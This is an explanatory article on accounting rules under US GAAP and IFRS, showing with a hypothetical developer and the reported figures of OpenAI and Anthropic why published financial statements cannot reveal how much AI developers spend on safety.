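# Why company accounts do not show AI safety spending: expense rules under US GAAP and IFRS

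## How financial statements sort a developer's costs

A company's financial statements report what it earned, spent, owns and owes. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish them every year, and an outside auditor checks them. As developers of artificial intelligence (AI) join the stock market, outsiders can learn from their accounts how fast sales are growing, how much goes to research and how large the losses are.

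A developer's accounts generally do not show outsiders how much it spends on safety. Safety spending here means the cost of work a developer does mainly to prevent harm from its models, such as testing them for dangerous abilities, researching how to make them behave as intended, running filters that catch misuse, and paying staff to review reports of abuse. No accounting standard defines the term. Because a company has to account for all of its costs, its accounts include safety spending, but only within larger totals that have other names. This results from how accounting rules sort costs and why they sort them that way.

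### The income statement and its notes

Most of a developer's costs reach the public through the income statement, also called the statement of profit or loss, which covers a period such as a quarter or a year. *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), a brochure from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of markets in shares and bonds, compares it to a set of stairs. Revenue is at the top, each step down subtracts one kind of cost, and the profit or loss is at the bottom. *What is an income statement?*, a later sheet by SEC staff, gives the example of a business with revenue of $835,000. Subtracting $250,000 for the direct cost of what it sold, $210,000 of operating expenses, $7,000 of interest and $77,000 of tax leaves $291,000 of net income.

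Each named amount on the face of the statement is a line item. The $210,000 in the example covers all the overhead of running the business, and the statement does not divide it further. Readers can look for more detail in the notes, the audited explanations and tables that follow the main statements. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules for most countries outside the United States. IFRS 18, its new standard on how companies present their accounts, requires notes that explain the line items and supply any other material information investors need (IASB, 2024). According to the SEC guide, notes cover topics such as accounting policies, income taxes, pensions and stock options.

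Annual reports and prospectuses also contain a lot of prose outside the financial statements, where management describes the year, the risks and the plans. A developer may describe its safety work there at length. International accounting standards apply only to the financial statements, which the IASB requires companies to distinguish clearly from everything else in the same document. An annual report can therefore describe safety research accurately and at length without a matching line item in the financial statements.

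### Who sets the rules

Nearly all the companies of interest follow one of two sets of rules, US GAAP or IFRS. US companies follow US GAAP ("generally accepted accounting principles"), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body formed in 1973, writes and organises into numbered topics such as ASC 730. The FASB's authority over companies that file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) comes from the SEC itself. The SEC (2003) recognised the FASB's standards as "generally accepted" under federal securities law and required companies to follow them unless it directs otherwise. It kept its own power to set accounting standards, though it noted that it had rarely rejected one of the FASB's. So either the FASB or the SEC could introduce a US requirement to report safety spending without waiting for the other.

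Elsewhere, most large companies follow IFRS, the IASB's standards, the older of which are called IAS. More than 140 jurisdictions require them, according to the IFRS Foundation's *About us* page. The IASB cannot impose its standards, and governments adopt them at their own pace. It issued IFRS 18 in April 2024, and the European Union adopted it in February 2026, according to XBRL International's *EU officially adopts IFRS 18* (2026). IFRS 18 replaces IAS 1 for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027.

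Neither body has separate rules for AI companies. Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), a guide from an accounting firm, notes that US GAAP has no standard specific to AI, so companies have to apply rules mostly written long before generative AI existed. A stated commitment to safety does not change which rules apply. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the US public, describes a legal structure consistent with a commitment to AI safety and responsibility. The cover also lists the company under the industry code for prepackaged software, 7372.

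### Function, nature and purpose

The salary of a researcher who tests a developer's models for dangerous abilities can be described by nature, function or purpose. By nature, meaning what the company bought, it is pay. By function, meaning the activity that used it, it is research and development. By purpose, meaning the aim it served, it is safety. All three descriptions are correct, and a company could in principle add up its costs under any of them.

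Under the IASB's IFRS 18, a company sorts its operating expenses by nature, by function or by a mixture of both, but not by purpose. It must choose whichever gives the most useful summary, and each line item must use only one of the two bases. A line by nature shows the resources consumed, such as raw materials, employee benefits or depreciation, regardless of the activity that consumed them. A line by function combines all the resources one activity used. Cost of sales, for instance, includes materials, pay and depreciation, while total pay is spread over cost of sales, research and several other lines.

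The Basis for Conclusions on the IASB's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2024) gives the board's reasons. Investors use figures by nature to forecast costs, since pay and materials respond differently when the economy changes. They use figures by function to calculate margins, such as how much of each dollar of sales is left after the cost of producing what the company sold. Both uses follow from the stated objective of financial statements, which is to help investors judge a company's future cash flows and how well management has looked after its resources. Preventing harm to people outside the company is relevant to that objective only if it affects cash flows or how investors judge management.

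The IASB considered making companies that report expenses by nature add figures by function, but dropped the idea because few investors wanted them. It also considered requiring a full breakdown of every function by nature, which investors would have found useful. Companies replied that they do not generally track costs that way and would need fundamental changes to their reporting systems, so the IASB settled for a shorter list. Finance departments already know function and nature well, so a breakdown by purpose would probably face stronger objections about both low investor demand and the changes needed to reporting systems.

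None of these rules forbids a company from showing safety spending. The IASB decided not to define "function" because it concluded that a workable definition would be too hard to write, so a developer with a distinct safety department could plausibly present "safety research" as a function of its own. IFRS 18 also requires extra line items where they are needed for a useful summary, and further detail in the notes where that detail is material. But the company makes those judgements itself, with investors in mind. Feedback to the board suggests that some companies treat the specific requirements, which do not include safety spending, as a checklist, partly because auditors and regulators are less likely to challenge a checklist than a judgement.

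Purpose does matter under US rules in one narrow case. Crowe explains that when a developer buys a dataset to train a model, the accounting depends on whether the company bought it for research and development or for a system already in production. This distinction determines when the cost reaches the income statement, but it doesn't show whether the aim was a safer model or a more saleable one. A collection of attacks on a model's safeguards and a collection of customer-service chats get the same treatment if both go into a research programme and neither has any other use.

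### Expensing and capitalising

When a company expenses a cost, it charges the full amount against profit on the income statement in the period it incurs the cost. If it capitalises the cost instead, it first records it as an asset, then charges it against profit over later years. Accountants call the yearly charge depreciation for physical assets such as servers, and amortisation for intangible ones such as software.

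US companies expense most research and development straight away. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) outlines the exception that matters for computing, which covers assets that a company buys from someone else and could also use outside the current project. Servers normally qualify. Suppose a developer buys servers for $1,000m and expects them to last five years. If it spreads the cost evenly, it charges $200m a year, and in a year when researchers use the servers, the $200m goes into research and development expense. A safety team that used a tenth of the servers' time would account for $20m of that expense every year, including the four years in which the company paid nothing for servers. A year's expenses therefore differ from the money paid out that year, and anyone reporting a safety figure would have to say which of the two it measured.

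### An invented developer

This example uses a hypothetical developer with $10,000m of operating expenses in one year. "Computing" covers both rented cloud capacity and depreciation on the company's own servers, though a real statement that classifies expenses by nature would usually list the two separately. "Cost of revenue" is the cost of serving customers, which for an AI developer is mostly the computing used to answer their requests.

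| Expenses, $m | Computing | Pay | Other | Total by function |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Research and development | 3,400 | 1,500 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Cost of revenue | 3,050 | 300 | 150 | 3,500 |
| Sales and marketing | 30 | 550 | 320 | 900 |
| General and administrative | 20 | 350 | 230 | 600 |
| Total by nature | 6,500 | 2,700 | 800 | 10,000 |

The company publishes the right-hand column if it reports by function, or the bottom row if it reports by nature. It keeps the twelve figures in the middle in its internal books, except where a rule requires the company to disclose some of them in the notes.

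Now suppose $600m of the total is safety spending. The company pays its safety researchers $200m, and their experiments use $150m of computing. Filters that screen customers' requests for misuse use $120m of computing, and the people who review suspected abuse are paid $80m. The remaining $50m is fees to outside firms, booked under general and administrative expenses.

| Safety spending, $m | Computing | Pay | Other | Total by function |
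| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Research and development | 150 | 200 | 0 | 350 |
| Cost of revenue | 120 | 80 | 0 | 200 |
| Sales and marketing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General and administrative | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total by nature | 270 | 280 | 50 | 600 |

Sorting costs by function puts $350m of the $600m in safety spending under research (out of $5,000m), $200m under cost of revenue (out of $3,500m), and $50m under administrative expenses (out of $600m). Sorting by nature puts $280m under pay (out of $2,700m), $270m under computing (out of $6,500m), and $50m under other costs (out of $800m). Safety's share is largest in pay, at about 10%, and smallest in computing, at about 4%. No line in either version consists mostly of safety spending.

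The example also simplifies by assuming that someone inside the developer knows the figure is $600m. In practice, one training run may teach a model both to follow instructions better and to refuse dangerous requests, and someone would have to decide how much of the run's computing to count as safety. Even if every developer had a perfect internal count, the figure would still be difficult to read from outside.

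### Two developers with the same accounts

The company above is Developer A, and Developer B is a hypothetical company that spends nothing on safety. A pays its safety researchers $200m and gives them $150m of computing. B spends the same sums on researchers who make its models faster. B also has no misuse filters, so it answers more customer requests with the $120m of computing that A uses to run them. It spends $80m on support staff instead of abuse reviewers, and it pays its $50m of outside fees to tax advisers.

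The two companies publish the same income statement, whichever basis they choose. Research and development is 5,000 for both, pay is 2,700 for both, and every other line matches. An outsider with only the two statements cannot tell which company has a safety programme.

Even if both companies published all twelve inner figures of the first table, the figures would match, because every dollar B redirected stayed within the same function and the same nature. Each cost can be written as c(*f*, *n*, *p*), the amount with function *f*, nature *n* and purpose *p*. A statement by function sums c over all natures and purposes, a statement by nature sums it over all functions and purposes, and the full grid of twelve figures sums it over purposes alone. Because all three sum over *p*, moving money between purposes within a cell of the grid changes none of them. The published figures are therefore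 consistent with any amount of safety spending from zero to $10,000m.

Year-on-year comparisons have the same problem. If A doubled its safety spending and changed nothing else, its expenses would rise by 6%. B could report the same increase on every line by doing more product research and hiring more support staff.

B could therefore announce that it spends $600m a year on safety without contradicting its income statement. A could likewise claim $1,500m, two and a half times what it actually spends. The law against misleading investors might deter both companies, and an auditor or regulator with access to the internal books could catch them, but a reader could not detect the false claims from the published figures.

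A reader can narrow the range only with a published figure that separates costs by purpose, or a statement about which lines include safety costs. If A had reported $350m on a line for "safety research", a reader would know that it spent at least that much on safety, which is enough to distinguish it from B. A statement that certain lines contain no safety costs would lower the upper limit, though not always by enough to be useful. If A disclosed that none of its safety spending falls under sales and marketing, the limit would drop from $10,000m to $9,100m.

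Any real set of accounts can therefore be judged by whether an outsider could work out the company's safety spending, or a useful limit on it, from what is published. A lower limit is useful if it is above zero, and an upper limit if it is low enough to contradict something the company might plausibly claim. Developer A's income statement gives no safety figure and shows only that the amount lies between zero and the company's total spending.

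## OpenAI's 2025 accounts and the US rule on research and development

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sorts its expenses under the same four headings as the invented developer. In 2025 it had about $34bn of costs, more than half of them for research and development, which is where a reader would first look for safety spending. A US rule from 1974 determines which costs count as research and development and how much OpenAI has to disclose about them.

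### How the figures became public

OpenAI is a private company and had no duty to publish these accounts. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 but had not decided when to sell shares (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Confidential submission lets SEC staff review a draft before investors see it. OpenAI does not appear to have released a public version since.

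In mid-June the journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited financial documents in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times independently verified them. The newspaper's own story put research and development at about $19bn and sales and marketing at close to $6bn, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysts' newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, treats OpenAI's numbers as "reported, not filed". An auditor has checked the accounts, but the public has only the parts journalists published, which include very little from the notes.

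Zitron's report gives the main line items for two years. For 2025, it also gives OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing and a major shareholder.

| $bn | 2024 | 2025 | Of which to Microsoft, 2025 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
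| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | |

Research and development made up 56% of OpenAI's costs in 2025, down from 63% in 2024. Research and development spending more than doubled in dollars, but sales and marketing spending grew fivefold. In both years, research and development spending exceeded revenue (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026).

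Many headlines reported a larger loss of $38.5bn. It differs from the operating loss mostly because of a $41.55bn charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants, partly offset by losses that OpenAI attributed to other owners. These items are not costs of OpenAI's work, so any safety spending is in the four expense lines in the table.

### The 1974 rule

Under ASC 730, US companies have to expense research and development as they incur it, although some software costs can become assets under separate rules. The FASB issued the original version of the standard, Statement No. 2, in October 1974, and KPMG describes the guidance as largely unchanged since then. According to a university thesis by Sinning, the FASB chose this rule because it considered the future benefits of individual projects highly uncertain. It also thought the link between spending and later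 benefit was too loose for an asset on the balance sheet to help investors judge a company's earning power.

That argument fits safety research at least as well as other research. A study of whether a model conceals its intentions might lead to a more saleable product, or to a published paper that helps competitors just as much. Expensing also helps outsiders, because a year's figure reflects work done in that year, apart from depreciation on equipment and similar charges. A large safety project from 2023 would therefore not inflate the total for 2025.

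ASC 730 defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that a company hopes will help it create or significantly improve a product, service or process. Development is the next step, turning knowledge into a plan or design. It includes designing and testing alternatives, building prototypes and running pilot plants.

Both definitions concern new or better products and processes, by whatever standard of "better" the company uses. A change that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent can be a significant improvement, just as a change that helps it write advertisements can. Most of a developer's safety research would therefore qualify as research and development. Studies not aimed at a product or process, such as a paper on how AI might affect elections, may not qualify. Their costs may belong under general and administrative expenses instead, though this is an inference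 from the definition.

Once an activity qualifies, its cost has five possible elements:

- materials, equipment and facilities
- staff pay
- intangible assets bought from others
- contract services
- a reasonable share of indirect costs

When a company tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, research and development expense includes the testers' salaries, outside biologists' fees, depreciation on the servers and part of the building's overhead. It also includes the cost of licensing test questions, either at once or through amortisation. General and administrative costs count only if they clearly relate to the research.

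The company has some discretion over how it allocates indirect costs, because ASC 730 requires the allocation to be reasonable but does not prescribe a method. Two developers that did identical work in identical buildings could therefore report somewhat different totals. KPMG explains that a company records the cost of outside contractors as they do the work, regardless of when they bill for it. If an outside laboratory charges $10m to test a model at a steady pace over ten months, six of them in 2025, then $6m belongs in the 2025 accounts even if the bill arrives in 2026.

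ASC 730 requires a company to disclose the total research and development cost it charged to expense in each period for which it presents an income statement, but it doesn't require a breakdown by project, team or aim. OpenAI's figures of $7.81bn for 2024 and $19.18bn for 2025 are totals of this kind.

### Which safety work counts

ASC 730 also lists examples of activities that typically count as research and development, and of activities that typically don't. *Definitions of Research and Development*, a US government compilation, reproduces the 1974 lists, which had nine entries each. The current lists in KPMG's handbook are almost identical, with one addition, a tenth qualifying activity that covers developing tools and components for use in research and development.

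The FASB wrote these lists with factories in mind. Several entries concern jigs, moulds and dies, and the "models" that companies test before production are physical ones. Applying the lists to AI safety therefore takes some interpretation, so the right-hand column below is an inference from their wording.

| Activity listed in ASC 730 | Counts as R&D? | Safety work that seems to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
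| Laboratory research to discover new knowledge | Yes | Studying how a model represents false statements internally |
| Testing to evaluate product alternatives | Yes | Comparing two ways of training a model to refuse dangerous requests |
| Building and testing prototypes before production | Yes | Checking an unreleased model for dangerous abilities |
| Modifying a product's design | Yes | Retraining that model after it fails a check |
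| Developing tools for research | Yes | Writing an automated set of safety tests |
| Quality control during commercial production, including routine testing | No | Monitoring a released model for misuse |
| Trouble-shooting breakdowns during commercial production | No | Responding when users find a way round a safeguard |
| Routine efforts to refine an existing product | No | Updating misuse filters every week |
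| Adapting a product to a customer's need | No | Tightening the filters for a school |

Spending on the work in the last four rows would mostly count as cost of revenue, since the work is part of running a service for customers. Some could count as administrative expenses, depending on which department does the work.

Two further exclusions in ASC 730 could matter to a developer. The standard does not cover research that a company performs for someone else under a contract. If a government paid OpenAI to study the risks of its models, the expense would be a cost of fulfilling that contract, even if the same researchers later did similar work for OpenAI itself. The standard also excludes processes that a company develops for its own selling or administration. A system that helps the legal department track complaints would probably be excluded, but a new kind of filter in a service that the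 company sells could qualify as research and development.

### Before and after release

In the table, work on an unreleased model usually counts as research and development, and routine work on a released one usually doesn't. Accountants have drawn a similar line in the drug industry for decades. KPMG's handbook says that the work needed to win regulatory approval for a new drug is generally research and development, however likely the drug is to succeed. Once the regulator approves the drug, further costs may fit better under cost of sales or selling, general and administrative expenses.

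Tests done after a drug is approved can look much like those done before, and KPMG warns that classifying them takes significant judgement. It generally treats work as research and development if it leads to a new product or to another approval for the same drug, but not if it is ongoing compliance or routine refinement. For example, if a company already sells a drug in one country, further procedures to get it approved in a second are still research and development, even if the second country usually approves similar drugs.

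Evaluating an AI model before release closely resembles the work before drug approval. The developer does not yet know whether the model is fit to sell, and may need to change it after seeing the results. The comparison is weaker for the release decision, which the developer usually makes itself. To judge whether a purchased research project is complete, KPMG's handbook uses regulatory approval for drugs but first customer acceptance for physical products that no government regulates. The second test is a closer parallel, and a model's release to customers seems to be the nearest equivalent.

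Other official US definitions of research and development have a similar boundary. According to the government compilation, the National Science Foundation's survey of industrial research excluded testing and evaluation "once a prototype becomes a production model". The tax rules reproduced in the compilation also exclude ordinary quality-control testing.

The boundary can split a single team's work. Suppose a team of testers costs $12m a year. From January to July it tests a model before release, and from August to December it runs the same tests on the released version to check that small updates have not weakened the safeguards. On this reading, $7m is research and development and $5m is cost of revenue. If the developer moved half of the pre-release testing to after release, its research and development expense would fall by $3.5m, but its safety spending would stay the same.

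AI models also have less clear-cut releases than drugs. A developer may let its own staff use a model for months, then give it to a few customers, and only later offer it to everyone. It may update a released model so often that it is hard to say when refinement becomes a new product. Monitoring logs used to catch abuse today may also help train the next model to resist it. If KPMG's guide for drugs is applied to AI, work that leads to a new model would be research and development. Zitron's report doesn't say how OpenAI classifies such work, so an outsider can't tell how much of its spending on safety testing is in the $19.18bn and how much is in the $7.5bn cost of revenue.

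### What divides OpenAI's research total

The only published breakdown of OpenAI's research and development expense is how much of it went to Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* calculates that Microsoft received about 55% of research and development expense and 81% of cost of revenue, but only 9% of sales and marketing and 3% of general and administrative expenses. Zitron believes that the $10.59bn of research payments to Microsoft were most likely for training models. The other $8.59bn presumably includes researchers' pay and computing from other suppliers.

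Cape Fear Advisors describes the Microsoft figures as related-party disclosures. US rules require companies to disclose material dealings with their major owners, because an owner could get better terms than an outsider would. The $10.59bn is disclosed because it went to Microsoft. If OpenAI ran safety experiments on Microsoft's servers, the figure would include computing for them along with computing for all other research there.

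Unpublished notes may contain more detail. Zitron described the documents as detailed and planned further reporting on them. However, ASC 730 gives little reason to expect a breakdown of research and development spending by purpose, because it requires only a total.

Outsiders have to estimate even basic components of OpenAI's costs. *Can AI companies become profitable*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the cost of running OpenAI's models from August to December 2025. It put staff costs at about $1bn, using headcounts, press reports on share awards and government visa filings. Safety spending is much harder to define than pay, so an outsider would also have to guess which staff to count and how much of their time to include.

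OpenAI's published figures, like the invented developer's, are too broad to give a useful estimate of safety spending. Based on these figures alone, OpenAI's safety spending in 2025 could have been anything from zero to its full $34bn of costs, with up to $19.18bn of that spending in research and development.

### Whether the SEC could ask for more

ASC 730 sets a minimum for disclosure. OpenAI could voluntarily break down its research total, and the SEC's staff could press it to do so, as they regularly do with drug developers.

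SEC staff review companies' filings and send them letters with questions, and the letters later become public. PwC's *Stay informed* (2013) collects sample comments sent to drug and medical device companies. In its guidance for health companies, PwC says the staff frequently ask for research and development expense by major product or project category. KPMG traces such requests to an SEC rule that companies must explain significant changes in their results. It lists three common breakdowns: by product or programme, by internal and external spending, and by the nature of the expense.

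Ionis, a US drug developer, provided investors with much more detail than a single research total. It reported $61.2m of drug discovery costs for 2015, including $11.9m of share-based pay, and gave the development costs of its major projects separately.

Investors in a drug company have a strong reason to want to know which drug the money was spent on, because it helps them judge future cash flows. Each drug can succeed or fail largely on its own, and one approval can account for most of a small company's value. Drug companies can also often attribute a contractor's bill for a clinical trial to a particular drug fairly easily.

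It is unclear whether SEC staff have asked any AI developer for a similar split. Cape Fear Advisors describe a letter that the staff sent to SpaceX on 29 May 2026, but it concerned a computing contract. SpaceX had disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25bn a month for computing, and the staff asked what consideration it had given to filing the agreement as a material contract. The SEC released that correspondence on 13 July, more than six weeks after the letter. Staff may have raised research spending with OpenAI when reviewing its confidential draft, and outsiders would not necessarily know yet.

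The practice may carry over only in part. Most leading developers have been private or part of much larger companies, so the staff have had few filings to comment on. The costs are also harder to separate, because one large training run may support a chatbot, a coding tool and a service for businesses, and the same research may improve several later models. Much of a developer's research is therefore more like Ionis's discovery work, which the company reported as a single total, than like a trial of one drug. Developers could still split costs by model, at least for the final training runs, and investors might well want them to.

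However, a split by model would not reveal safety spending. A line for OpenAI's next model would combine the cost of making it more capable with the cost of testing it for dangerous abilities. Spending figures for individual drugs have the same limitation, because a clinical trial commonly tests a drug's effectiveness and safety on the same patients, and the project's cost covers both.

The precedent would help if safety research were a programme with its own budget. A developer with a standing team that studies how to keep models under control could report that team's costs as a separate programme, much as Ionis reported drug discovery. Outsiders would then know the least the developer had spent on safety, although the figure would leave out safety work inside product teams and monitoring recorded in cost of revenue.

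SEC staff would have little reason to insist on it. The rule KPMG cites concerns significant changes in results, and safety research may be too small to cause one. If OpenAI had spent $350m on safety research in 2025, the same amount as the invented developer, this would be under 2% of its research and development expense. Even if all of that spending were new that year, it would explain only about 3% of the $11.4bn increase since 2024. A reviewer trying to understand the increase would learn far more by asking about computing.

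Any breakdown the staff obtained this way would normally appear in management's discussion and analysis, which is outside the audited financial statements. An auditor would have checked the research total but given no opinion on whether management had assigned the right share of it to safety.

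## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and expenses sorted by nature

OpenAI's four headings are common among US software companies, but US rules do not require them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorted the expenses in its income statement by nature instead. Its largest expense line covers computing for all purposes, and another covers staff. Like OpenAI's research heading, the computing line does not show how much was spent on safety.

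### The SEC's list of captions

US GAAP has no general rule on whether companies should sort expenses by function or by nature. It requires them to disclose particular amounts, such as the research and development total under ASC 730, and leaves most of the layout to them. The SEC is more specific. Its rules on the form and content of financial statements, Regulation S-X, treat banks, insurers and some other businesses separately, and Rule 5-03 lists the captions for commercial companies. After revenue, the operating captions are:

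- costs and expenses applicable to sales and revenues
- other operating costs and expenses
- selling, general and administrative expenses
- provision for doubtful accounts and notes
- other general expenses

These are mostly functions. Research and development is not on the list, although technology companies usually report it on its own line. It fits under other operating costs, where a company must state any material amount separately. A developer could add a line for safety research in the same way.

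Companies can also depart from the list, because the captions apply only where they fit the business and the SEC can permit other arrangements. US airlines have long listed wages, fuel and landing fees on the face of their income statements. Nearly everything an airline buys goes into carrying passengers and freight, so investors learn more from its exposure to oil prices than from a split of costs by department. Anthropic may have reasoned similarly about computing, which is by far its largest cost.

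SEC staff can question a company's expense layout when they review a filing, but the company can't claim their approval afterwards. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy.

### The expense lines

Anthropic filed the prospectus on 26 October 2026, with results to the end of June. It added third-quarter results in a first amendment on 2 November, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The company then listed on Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3bn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

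Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945bn in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334bn a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Expenses for the same half-year were $3.15bn for personnel and $3.17bn for sales, marketing and partnerships (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). For the third quarter, research firm Sacra puts compute and infrastructure at $9.863bn (*Anthropic*), and personnel expense was $1.711bn (Dina, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, 2026).

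| $bn | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Revenue | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | 9.86 |
| Personnel | 3.15 | 1.71 |
| All other operating expenses | 4.88 | 5.95 |
| Total operating expenses | 16.98 | 17.52 |
| Operating loss | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The totals here are revenue plus the operating loss, and "all other operating expenses" is what remains after subtracting computing and personnel. In the first half, sales, marketing and partnerships made up $3.17bn of that remainder, and Franzen does not itemise the other $1.7bn or so. The interim statements to September are unaudited, unlike OpenAI's figures for 2025.

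The layout sorts expenses only partly by nature. Computing and personnel are things the company bought, but sales and marketing is an activity. If the personnel line includes the pay of sales staff, the sales and marketing line covers only the activity's other costs, such as advertising and payments to partners. Those payments could be large. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the company does not disclose how much it pays each of them.

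None of these three lines is research and development. ASC 730 applies whichever layout a company uses, so Anthropic should still disclose a total for research and development, most likely in the notes. Neither Franzen nor Sacra gives one. Readers could compare such a total with OpenAI's $19.18bn, but it would have the same limitation.

### What the computing line combines

Anthropic uses computing for at least four things:

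- training new models
- answering customers' requests
- its own staff's work
- safety experiments and safeguards

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the company's computing figures include the cost of both training models and serving customers. Internal use is probably smaller but can be intensive. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching biological datasets at its life-sciences laboratory.

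Even a perfect split of the computing line into training, serving and internal use would not isolate safety work, which uses computing in all three. Refusal training is part of training runs, misuse filters run while the model serves customers, and researchers use Claude to write and grade safety tests, much as other staff use it to write code.

Some projects are hard to classify as safety work or not, even when considered individually. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model's inner workings. Sacra says the company has no plans to deploy it. A regulator might use such a tool to check a developer's statements about its models, which sounds like safety, while a customer might use it to confirm that it got the model it paid for. The accounts record the project's computing and pay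 on their respective lines, so nobody preparing the income statement has to decide what the project was for.

Sorting expenses by nature may appeal to Anthropic partly because it avoids deciding how to divide computing costs among functions. A developer can move the same chips from training to serving customers within hours, so a statement by function requires it to measure each use and allocate the cost, while a statement by nature only requires it to add up what it owes its suppliers. Most of the computing expense is probably for rented capacity, because Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482m in the first half (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

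The line also changes for reasons unrelated to the amount of work. About half of the third quarter's computing, $5.0bn, came under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If short-term capacity cost 50% more, a set of safety experiments that would have added $10m to expenses on long-term capacity would have added $15m on short-term capacity.

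Pay can distort a trend in the other direction. Personnel expense fell from $1.857bn in the second quarter to $1.711bn in the third because some option awards had fully vested, Dina explains. Stock-based pay, which made up $1.1bn of the third-quarter figure, is recorded as an expense as employees earn their awards. The recorded expense of a safety team could therefore have fallen even if its members and workload stayed the same. An internal count of safety spending would have to adjust for both effects before anyone could read a rise or fall as a change in effort.

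### Why revenue per dollar of computing is not a gross margin

Anthropic publishes a ratio it calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. It was about 0.40 in early 2025, 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 in the third. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the inverse, spending on computing per dollar of revenue, which fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026.

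Sacra warns that the ratio of 48 cents to the dollar does not establish a gross margin. A gross margin deducts only the cost of producing what a company sold, which excludes the cost of training next year's model or studying how models deceive their users. Subtracting the 48 cents from each dollar of sales therefore does not show that Anthropic keeps 52 cents before other costs.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Call the ratio *r*, and let *s* be the share of computing expense that goes on serving customers. If computing were the only cost of producing sales, then

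gross margin = 1 − *s*/*r*

In the third quarter *r* was 1.72. If 80% of computing served customers, the gross margin would have been about 53%, and if 30% did, about 83%. The lowest possible value is 42%, which assumes that all computing served customers and none was used for training. These figures leave out support staff and other costs of sales, which would lower all three. Because *r* is the same in every case, a reader cannot use it to work out which figure is close to the truth.

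The headline of a newsletter by Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, cites an 85% margin. If that margin applied to all of the first half's revenue, costs would be only about $2.4bn, but computing alone was $8.9bn. The margin would therefore have to exclude most of the computing expense, presumably as training and research.

Spending on safety computing lowers the ratio, just as a bad chip contract does. Suppose 4% of the third quarter's computing spending, or about $395m, went to safety experiments and filters, which is roughly the share at the invented developer. If Anthropic had cancelled all of it and kept the same revenue, its ratio would have been 1.79 instead of 1.72. Investors would have seen slightly better efficiency but could not have told that it came from dropping safety work. The effect is small next to the ratio's fall from 2.08 to 1.72,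 which Anthropic blamed mainly on short-term computing, so management probably has only a weak reason to cut safety work to improve the ratio.

### The two layouts compared

OpenAI's layout by function and Anthropic's layout, mostly by nature, answer almost opposite questions.

| Question | By function | Mostly by nature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does it cost to serve customers? | Yes, as cost of revenue | No |
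| What is the gross margin? | Yes | No |
| How much goes to research and development? | Yes | Only if a note gives the total |
| How much goes to computing? | No | Yes |
| How much goes to staff? | No | Yes |
| How exposed is the company to the price of chips? | Only roughly | Yes |
| How much goes to safety? | No | No |

A reader can calculate OpenAI's 2025 gross margin, about 43%, from its line items, but can't calculate Anthropic's from the three lines it reports. However, Anthropic publishes its personnel cost, while Epoch AI had to estimate OpenAI's. The US breakdown rules that start in 2027 will narrow this gap by requiring companies that report by function to disclose some costs by nature in the notes.

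The layout by nature gives outsiders a modest advantage in estimating safety spending, because they can work out an average cost per employee. A TechRadar article cited by Dina put that average at more than $100,000 a month. If someone counted 300 safety researchers at Anthropic from public profiles, their pay at that rate would come to roughly $90m a quarter, or about 5% of the personnel line. A layout by function does not allow this estimate, because the research total combines pay with computing.

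The estimate is still weak. The headcount would come from outside the accounts, for example from a professional networking site, and safety researchers may earn much more or less than the average. There is no equivalent method for their computing, because outsiders can't count the chips they use. Anthropic spent over five times as much on computing as on staff in the third quarter, so the safety computing missing from the estimate could easily cost more than the safety staff.

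Anthropic's accounts imply that it spent at most $3.15bn on safety staff in the first half of 2026, assuming the personnel line includes all staff pay, and at most $8.95bn on safety computing. Both limits are too high to be useful, and neither line establishes a minimum above zero.

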